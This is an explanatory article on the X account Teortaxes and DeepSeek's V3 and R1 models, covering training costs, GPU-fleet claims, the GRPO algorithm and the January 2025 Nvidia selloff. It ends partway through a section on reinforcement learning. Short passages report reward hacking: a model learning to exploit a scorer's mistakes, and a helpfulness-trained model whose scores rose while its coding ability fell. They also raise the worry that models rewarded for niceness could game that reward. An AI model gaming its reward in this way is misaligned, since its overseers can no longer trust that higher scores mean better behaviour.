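# Teortaxes on DeepSeek-V3, R1 and the January 2025 market reaction

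## Who is Teortaxes, and what did DeepSeek release?

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous X account that follows and openly champions the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. One week later, on 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, fell sharply. Many AI researchers read the account for its views on what DeepSeek's models had cost, how the company had trained them, and whether investors had understood either.

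### The account

Teortaxes openly favors DeepSeek. The account's profile includes the phrase "stan #1" ("stan" is internet slang for a devoted fan). DeepSeek's logo is a little blue whale (Protothema, *Liang Wenfeng*, 2025), and Teortaxes calls the company "the Whale".

The account says it has supported DeepSeek since 2023, the year the company started. One of DeepSeek's early models, a small one for programming, came out on 2 November 2023, according to *DeepSeek Coder 6.7B*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models. Firmer evidence comes from the last days of December 2024, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to V3 in *DeepSeek v3*. In the posts he reproduced, Teortaxes writes as someone who had used the previous model, V2.5, long enough to be annoyed by it.

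Teortaxes is a DeepSeek partisan, but acknowledged its weaknesses in the same posts. V3 had come 22nd on AidanBench, a test that rewards a model for giving many different answers while staying coherent. Teortaxes blamed the test, arguing that it combines several qualities into one number, so that a repetitive model scores badly however well it follows instructions. But Teortaxes granted that every DeepSeek model was "*very repetitive*", called this a "huge defect", and suspected that DeepSeek still trailed the leading Western companies in post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. Teortaxes also said the explanation would be wrong if V3 turned out to score low on coherence as well as on novelty.

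Mowshowitz instead thought V3 was simply poor at what AidanBench measures, though presumably much better than its rank. Anton, another user in the same collection, had run 10,000 short prompts to test instruction-following. V3 got 51.7% right, against 64.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 59% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These results count against Teortaxes's impression that V3 was at Sonnet's level in following instructions, at least for mechanical ones such as using or avoiding particular words.

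### What survives of the posts

Outside X, most people encounter Teortaxes in other writers' roundups. Mowshowitz quotes posts under the account's name, usually without the date or surrounding thread. The V3 posts can still be dated to within a few days, since DeepSeek released the model on 26 December and Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), dates the earlier roundup to 31 December. It is often harder to tell what Teortaxes was replying to. Mowshowitz's own verdict tends to come directly after a quoted exchange, so readers can easily confuse the two.

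Teortaxes's tone also makes the posts hard to interpret. They are short, ironic and full of in-jokes, and a joke may contain a real observation. In one of the December posts, Teortaxes recalls that threatening V2.5 with the overthrow of the Chinese Communist Party "or whatever" was sometimes enough to stop it repeating itself. It is unclear how literally to take this, but the loops were real, and other users complained about them too.

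Paraphrases of Teortaxes's posts can also be unreliable. AI News is a newsletter that condenses AI discussion from X, Reddit and Discord. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the X summary in its issue *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025). According to that summary, Teortaxes discussed how V3 shows the ability to train a model of 236 billion parameters 42% faster than an older one. But V3 has 671 billion parameters, and 236 billion is the size of its predecessor, V2. The summary also credits Teortaxes with introducing three AI agents called Grace, Kane and Flows, which looks like somebody else's product announcement. In May 2024, AI News reported as serious what was almost certainly a joke by Teortaxes, that a deal between OpenAI and Reddit was a bigger breakthrough than Q*, a much-rumoured OpenAI research project.

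The writer Gwern Branwen's *'DeepSeek' directory*, a long bibliography, lists two Teortaxes posts among the research papers, identifying the account only by its handle. The account's wording is safe to quote where someone has copied it out, as Mowshowitz does, but a machine-written summary is at best a sign that Teortaxes posted about the subject.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the fund in 2015 to trade using mathematical algorithms instead of human analysis, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025). By 2021, High-Flyer was managing 100 billion yuan, about $13.8 billion at the exchange rate Baptista used in another Reuters story. Almost all of China's other top quantitative funds had founders with some experience at American or European firms,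 but High-Flyer's team had learned the business in China, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a Chinese profile of the fund.

Ma (2025) writes in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* that Liang also began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, for what was then a side project in AI, and launched DeepSeek in 2023. That year High-Flyer announced that it would set up an independent research group to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek therefore started with a wealthy parent company and a stock of hardware. This matters for the later argument about cost, because the $5.6 million figure covers neither the purchase of chips nor the research before the final training run.

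Even in China, the AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek: The View from China*. An English-language account that had followed the company closely before then had a head start on almost everyone who began writing about it in January.

### V3

Most language models start as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then fine-tuned the model on example answers and applied some reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes these steps.

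V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but it uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. It does this with a design called a mixture of experts. Within a layer of the network, many small blocks of computation, called experts, replace one large block. A small component called a router scores each expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) describes the router as sending a user's request to the best-equipped network. That is roughly right, but the routing happens separately for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer.

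If the router in a mixture-of-experts model keeps favouring the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustable bias added to each expert's score, which it lowered when the expert had too much work and raised when the expert had too little. V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model must keep in memory about earlier text, and it was trained to predict more than one upcoming token at a time.

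This saves computation, but all 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory because any expert may be needed for the next token. Mowshowitz quotes an early user who ran V3 on eight AMD MI300X data-centre processors at 17 tokens per second, ten times slower than it should have been. Past 60,000 tokens of text, the speed fell to two tokens per second. The company Exo Labs spread the model across eight Mac Minis.

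Such experiments were possible because V3 has open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek calls it "fully open-source", which overstates its openness because the company did not publish the training data. The V3 licence also prohibited certain uses, including military applications and generating false information, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

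Mowshowitz judged V3 the best open model available, plausibly level with GPT-4o but short of Claude Sonnet. Its price drew as much comment as its quality. Using V3 through DeepSeek's servers cost $0.28 per million tokens of output, against $15 for Sonnet, and some claimed that V3 beat Sonnet at a 53rd of the price. Mowshowitz rejected the claim because V3 did not beat Sonnet. The ratio was also temporary. When it released the model, DeepSeek (2024) announced that the introductory rate would end on 8 February and that output would then cost $1.10 per million tokens, about a 14th of Sonnet's price.

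### R1

DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base model it had used for V3, this time to reason. Before answering, R1 writes out its working, called a chain of thought, where it can try an approach, check it and start again. Users could read the full chain of thought.

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits mathematics and programming well, because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. In its model card for R1, DeepSeek describes two stages of reinforcement learning, aimed at better reasoning and at matching human preferences, and two stages of fine-tuning on examples to give the model a starting point. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, and a related experimental model, R1-Zero, became central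 to the argument over what R1 had shown.

When it released R1, DeepSeek (2025) said the model performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, code and reasoning. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence much looser than V3's, and invited others to sell products built with the model and to train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. It also released six small distilled models. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, twice V3's regular rate, and used more tokens per question because it wrote out its working.

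R1 grew out of V3, but the finished V3 released in December had already learned from the outputs of an earlier model in the R1 series, according to the technical report. DeepSeek had previewed that series in November, which is why Teortaxes could refer in December to how "r1" opens its chain of thought, weeks before R1's official release.

Both models are now old. DeepSeek had reached V4 by April 2026, as Willison, in *35 posts tagged "deepseek"*, records.

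### From the V3 release to the selloff

Press accounts disagree on some of the dates, so the release dates below are DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek (2025) announced its phone app on 15 January, for iPhones and Android. Jiang, in the South China Morning Post, reports that it was in the US App Store from 10 January, while Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) gives 13 January and describes an app for iPhones only. All three could be right if DeepSeek released the app in stages and announced it once the Android version was ready.

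| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with its weights and a technical report |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces its free app, which runs on V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 under the MIT licence |
| By 27 January 2025 | The app overtakes ChatGPT to reach first place in the US App Store |
| 27 January 2025 | AI-related shares fall, and Nvidia loses 17% |

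The app climbed the download charts after R1's release. DeepSeek had added the reasoning model to its chatbot, free and with no limit on use, so anyone with a phone could read its reasoning. The selloff had begun in Asia and Europe by the morning of 27 January. Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported falls at the chip-equipment makers ASML and Advantest and attributed them to DeepSeek's claim of much lower training costs. But DeepSeek had published its cost estimate with V3 a month earlier, and R1 had been out for a week.

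Commentators disagreed about whether $5.6 million was the full cost of building a model like V3 or only the cost of the last step. Researchers argued over how much of R1's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the base model. Investors had to decide whether cheaper AI would reduce or increase Nvidia's sales.

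## What did the $5.6 million figure measure, and who misread it?

The $5.6 million is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for V3's final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours used by an assumed hourly rent per chip. In January 2025, some people treated the result as DeepSeek's total budget. Others refused to believe it because they had heard that DeepSeek secretly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

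### Where the number comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, each being one graphics processor working for one hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
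|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, accounts for about 96% of the GPU-hours. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, which almost certainly doesn't include training the earlier R1-series model whose outputs V3 learned from.

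The $2 rental price per GPU-hour is less certain than the number of hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on what it calls "our cluster", so it probably never paid that rent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

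DeepSeek stated the main exclusions right after giving the total. The figure covers only V3's official training, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see the effect. It also excludes salaries, and it includes the cost of buying chips only to the extent that a rental price reflects it.

### Are the hours plausible?

Anyone can check roughly whether 2.664 million GPU-hours is enough for the pretraining that DeepSeek describes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For V3, the sum includes only the 37 billion parameters in use for each token. The total is therefore

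6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The 2.664 million hours come to about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. The H800's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training, is about 990 trillion. V3's chips would have run at about 35% of that.

That is an ordinary speed. Willison compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens. The same calculation for Llama gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. Meta needed 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek mainly because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. OpenAI has since reported a training run similar in size to V3's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight model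 gpt-oss.

A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The paper gives a speed of 385 trillion operations per second per GPU. This is a little above the rough estimate because it includes the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which the factor of six leaves out.

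Epoch AI, an outside group, did a similar calculation and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs. It estimated that V3's training ran the chips at about 23% of their peak speed. That percentage is lower because Epoch AI used the peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips can do about twice as fast and which DeepSeek used for much of the training. Epoch AI also assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. Against the faster version's 8-bit peak, the figure would be nearer 17%.

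Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much. Much of the answer is that V3's experts sit on different chips, which must constantly send data to one another. Epoch AI estimated that one part of this traffic, sending each token to its experts during prediction, could have taken more than 11 days. All the traffic together could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by having the chips calculate while sending data, and restricted each token to experts on at most four of the eight-chip machines.

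V3's quality also made people suspicious. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. It attributes the difference to V3's better methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise argued that V3's cost was on an existing trend.

The arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's chips could have done the work it described in the time it reported, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek did more. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but not the training tokens. If DeepSeek had reported half the true number of both tokens and hours, the calculation would come out the same.

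The arithmetic also can't be used to distinguish an H800 from an H100, since both calculate equally fast. The engineering is better evidence. Nvidia cut the speed of the links within each machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second on the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek worked around this by avoiding a common way of splitting up the training that depends on fast links, and by setting aside part of each chip to manage communication. A company training on H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

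### The final run as the whole bill

On the day of the selloff, McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, that DeepSeek said it had made R1 in two months for under $6 million. DeepSeek had given those figures only for V3's training run, and had not yet published any cost for R1.

The same article quotes Gavin Baker, an investor who called a $6 million price for R1 wildly misleading and pointed to the costs that DeepSeek itself had listed as excluded. He argued that a $6 million run could produce a model as good as R1 if the lab had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, called the figure "almost surely" a marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more run for a company that already has its chips and staff.

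In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, tried to estimate the costs outside the $5.6 million figure. Labs usually test ideas on many small models before a large run. Lambert thought DeepSeek's pretraining experiments had probably used two to four times as much compute as the run itself, or about $11 million to $22 million at the same rental rate. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training method for one release, Tülu 3.

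Lambert's much larger estimate of $500 million, or even more than $1 billion, is for a year of running DeepSeek, including chips and staff. He admitted that he knew little about the costs of doing business in China. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, the technologist Nabeel Qureshi similarly guessed that DeepSeek had probably spent more than $1 billion on chips, and was spending hundreds of millions a year on running costs and at least $50 million a year on about 150 researchers. Neither knew DeepSeek's accounts. Their totals also cover work on other models, while the $5.6 million figure is for V3 alone, so they do not measure the same thing.

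No post by Teortaxes attacking this misreading has turned up, but the account did raise the exclusions with Lambert, who had written that "the cited numbers are not yet true". Lambert later added a note thanking Teortaxes and explaining that he mostly meant the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had said openly that the costs were incomplete. So Teortaxes evidently knew how little the figure covered, even while defending it.

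### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

The 50,000 figure dates to at least November 2024, a month before V3, when Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, posted that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two versions for China, the H800 and the H20. Patel was replying to the idea that DeepSeek had only its older cluster of 10,000 A100s, from the generation before Hopper. He praised DeepSeek's research and said the company was not using "that many fewer GPUs" than its rivals.

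Others gave the same number for different chips. Lambert cited Patel for the equivalent of 50,000 A100s, which would be a much weaker fleet. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Wang said DeepSeek could not talk about them because they violated American export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of this. Wang gives no source in the remarks McKenna quotes, so it is only a guess that he was repeating Patel's number.

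Wang's version made the claim much more serious, because having 50,000 hidden H100s would have meant evading export controls on a huge scale. Some Hopper chips could reach China legally. Sherwood News reports that the United States did not ban exports of the H800 until October 2023, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 there in January 2025. Wang's version also gave people a reason to dismiss what DeepSeek had said about training V3.

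Patel's own firm rejected Wang's version on 31 January. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, but said this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". They estimated that these included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. The remaining 30,000 or so are presumably H20s, which are much slower than H100s for training but good at running finished models.

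These are one firm's estimates, and the article refers readers to a separate SemiAnalysis product for the details. If they are right, Wang overstated the number of H100s by a factor of five. But even 10,000 H100s would contradict DeepSeek's claim, as McKenna reports it, to have only H800s and A100s. McKenna was paraphrasing, and had just misattributed the cost of V3 to R1, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek lied.

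DeepSeek could have 50,000 Hoppers and still have trained V3 cheaply. V3 used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. All 50,000 together would complete 2.788 million GPU-hours in less than two and a half days. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, keeps them in different places, and uses them for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed its training network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

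The size of the fleet does affect the company's total costs. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They called the $6 million headline "wrong" because the figure covered only part of the total. But Patel did not think DeepSeek had made up the training run. According to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*, he called it "very efficient" and said it had taken a lot of experimentation to achieve.

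### "Whale Will Never Lie To Us"

In a late January post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Teortaxes called the H100 claim the "50K H100s conspiracy theory" and warned that prominent people who spread it were underestimating the damage to their reputations. Teortaxes wrote that they would not convince technically literate people and would instead "be recognized as frauds".

Teortaxes also endorsed an estimate of V3's pretraining cost as the best available. The estimate allowed for the extra work V3's design creates and for DeepSeek's methods of reducing it. Teortaxes concluded, "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us". Mowshowitz's copy of the post does not name the estimate's author. Epoch AI's calculation would fit the description, but there is no evidence that it is the one Teortaxes meant.

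Mowshowitz called this "uncharacteristically naive". He thought it was laughable to suggest that any AI company, Chinese or not, would never lie. He also doubted that people suffer meaningfully for making false claims about AI, even provably false ones.

But Mowshowitz agreed with Teortaxes about the training run. Until he saw better evidence, he would still believe that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s for about $5.5 million, though he thought the full cost was orders of magnitude higher. He held this view even though Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst he considered sincere, said DeepSeek had trained on H100s. Mowshowitz also thought DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie about its costs, which is a good reason to rely on the arithmetic rather than the company's character.

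The line about the Whale is probably at least half a joke, given Teortaxes's usual style, and Mowshowitz may have taken it too literally. Still, Teortaxes concluded more from the estimate than it could support, because showing that one training run was plausible doesn't show which other chips DeepSeek owned. "Conspiracy theory" is a fair name for the claim that DeepSeek hid 50,000 H100s and lied about the run, but not for Patel's estimate of 50,000 Hoppers.

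### The cost of R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so most of R1's extra cost came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not publish this cost when it released R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, and that the true number would have shown that the company had more GPUs than it had suggested.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning from the R1 paper. It assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens of answers over 8,000 training steps in the first phase, which would cost about $1 million. A second phase of the same size would double that. But Epoch AI was unsure how many answers DeepSeek used at each step and thought the true number might be half what it had assumed, so it settled on about $1 million for both phases together.

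DeepSeek published its own figures for the training cost of R1 in September 2025, in a supplement to the Nature paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train the experimental R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing the examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

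This is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. It also counts against SemiAnalysis's suspicion, since DeepSeek used only a quarter as many chips as it had for V3. The evidence again comes from DeepSeek itself, but another Chinese company, MiniMax, has reported something similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model as taking three weeks on 512 H800s and costing $0.53 million.

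The new $294,000 figure was as easy to misread as the $5.6 million one. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported it as the cost of training R1, far below estimates for American competitors. But it does not include the cost of training V3's base model or of the earlier experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100s. Adding V3's training run brings the total to about $5.9 million. Fortune's "under $6 million" for R1 therefore turned out to be about right for the training runs alone, though DeepSeek had not given that figure for R1.

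## What did Teortaxes think R1 showed about reinforcement learning?

Teortaxes thought R1 had shown that a simple training method could keep improving a strong model for as long as DeepSeek could supply the computing power. "There is no ceiling to basic good-enough GRPO and a strong base model," the account wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *On DeepSeek's r1*, calling this "the whole recipe". GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm behind R1. Teortaxes also thought that, given the compute, DeepSeek could match OpenAI's next reasoning model, the still unreleased o3, within a month.

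### How GRPO works

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model. For each question, training goes through five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A rule scores each answer, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
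5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Researchers call the result of step 4 the answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If the model gets 2 of 8 answers right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces correct answers more strongly when they are rare. If all eight were wrong, every score would equal the average, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

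GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which steps were good. It also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from an earlier copy.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it was simple and used less memory and computation, which fits Teortaxes's description of it as "good-enough".

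### R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero was DeepSeek's purest test of the recipe. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without first fine-tuning on worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded it for a correct answer and for marking off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

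R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the revised version of DeepSeek's paper. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

Some of the AIME 2024 questions could have been in V3's training data. DeepSeek removed text that matched its test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. AIME 2025 is a better test because its questions came out after R1's training. The finished R1 solved 75% of them, against 80% for OpenAI's o1, so leaked questions can't explain most of R1's ability.

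R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model was weak at writing and general conversation. DeepSeek added several training stages to make R1. In the table, AlpacaEval 2.0 is a test in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL alone on V3's base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
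| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Added RL on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from Dev2 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Added RL on both reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 a much better assistant but added less than two points on AIME. R1-Zero beat R1 on a test of graduate-level science, by 75.8% to 71.5%, and on a Chinese mathematics competition, by 88.1% to 78.8%. These results are the best evidence for Teortaxes's view, because they show that the basic recipe had already produced nearly all of R1's ability on problems with checkable answers.

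A strong base model mattered too. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. The method began to work with larger models, but not equally well with all of them. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples from R1's training.

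### What Teortaxes thought was missing

Teortaxes thought R1 was worse than o1. After a programmer called Taelin praised o1 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, Teortaxes agreed that even the ordinary o1 was "clearly substantially ahead of r1". Asked where o1 was better, Teortaxes pointed to iterative, back-and-forth work, where R1 too easily attributed its own words to the user. In another post, Teortaxes said R1 "constantly confuses" user and assistant.

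DeepSeek's training data probably explains this. The 800,000 examples averaged about one exchange each, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem because they consist of single questions. On AIME 2024, for example, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%.

Teortaxes had been just as blunt about V3, blaming its repetitiveness on weak post-training and calling its "doom loops", in which it repeats itself endlessly, DeepSeek's "most atrocious failure mode". The model tended to begin each new attempt by copying the last one, even when it was close to a solution. In posts included in Mowshowitz's December roundup, Teortaxes wondered whether this was an inherent defect of GRPO or of V3's attention design. A month later, Teortaxes described GRPO as half of a recipe with no ceiling.

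Teortaxes expected DeepSeek to fix R1's shortcomings easily. Mowshowitz agreed about features such as multi-turn conversation and function calling, which lets a model operate other software. He also agreed that DeepSeek had simply lacked the resources, mainly compute, to work on them.

But Teortaxes also wrote that Liang might urgently need "1000 more engineers" for R2, R1's expected successor, as well as more chips. The engineers didn't have to be geniuses, but they would have to create varied tasks with checkable results, and filters for selecting good ones. This seriously qualifies the "no ceiling" claim. With GRPO, a model can learn only from questions whose answers can be scored, and it learns nothing more from a question once all its answers to it are right. More compute would then be of little use without harder or more varied tasks.

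DeepSeek's paper originally gave almost no detail about these tasks, as the pseudonymous user 1a3orn complained at the time. The revised version lists about 80,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also did little RL on software engineering, where each test takes a long time to run. DeepSeek says that scaling up pure RL for complex tasks without a reliable score is an "open challenge".

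The two posts are compatible if "no ceiling" means only that the algorithm doesn't limit progress, but they are harder to reconcile if DeepSeek needed only compute to reach o3's level in a month. Mowshowitz doesn't date either post, so Teortaxes may have changed position between them.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz doubted that DeepSeek could reach o3's level just by scaling up. He wrote that the belief that something will keep scaling "has a track record of working right up until it doesn't". He couldn't rule out that Teortaxes was right. He expected DeepSeek to make progress with more compute, but thought it would be harder and slower.

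Another, more specific reason for his doubt was that R1's chain of thought looked to him like an ordinary person thinking, only faster and with far more knowledge. If the method were about to go well beyond that, he would have expected some sign of it. He held this view tentatively, and allowed that doing many simple things well might be enough.

Teortaxes had some reason for optimism. R1-Zero's reasoning was still getting longer late in training, and its scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers after 8,200 steps. DeepSeek also used only 512 chips for the run. This suggests that DeepSeek stopped before the method reached its limit, though it doesn't show how much further the method could go.

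### Models that train each other

Teortaxes next predicted multi-agent training. One copy of the model, "DeepSeek-Prompter", would keep setting tasks and making demands, while another, "DeepSeek-Solver", would respond and use software tools. This would let DeepSeek train on long exchanges without a person writing the other side. Teortaxes also hoped the training would give the model an "ego boundary", so that the model stopped mistaking its own words for the user's. Mowshowitz thought the approach was certainly worth trying, but had no idea how well it would work.

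In the same post Teortaxes predicted that "RLHF dies in 2025". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human judgments of which answers are better. By that strict definition, DeepSeek had already replaced part of RLHF in R1's helpfulness training, by having V3 compare pairs of answers and using the results to train a scoring model. But the scores still stood in for human preferences, and training on preferences was still very useful. The scores were part of the last stage of training, in which R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points.

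The blogger Zack Davis asked what taking humans out of the training loop would mean for safety. He also asked whether there was a plan for alignment, meaning making the models behave as people intend, or a reason to think that readable reasoning would make it easy. Teortaxes replied that training should reward both the Prompter and the Solver for being "very nice", after which it would be "mostly smooth sailing", then added that it "might be harder than I put it". Mowshowitz laughed and agreed that it would be harder. He didn't think that getting both models to be nice would be enough.

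DeepSeek's own results support Davis's worry. No simple rule can check whether an answer is nice, so another model would have to score it. When DeepSeek trained a model with its helpfulness scorer, the scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Two models rewarded for niceness could likewise learn to raise their scores without becoming nicer, with no person checking their answers.

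### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The "no ceiling" claim also depends on whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, the base model limits how far RL can improve it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128.

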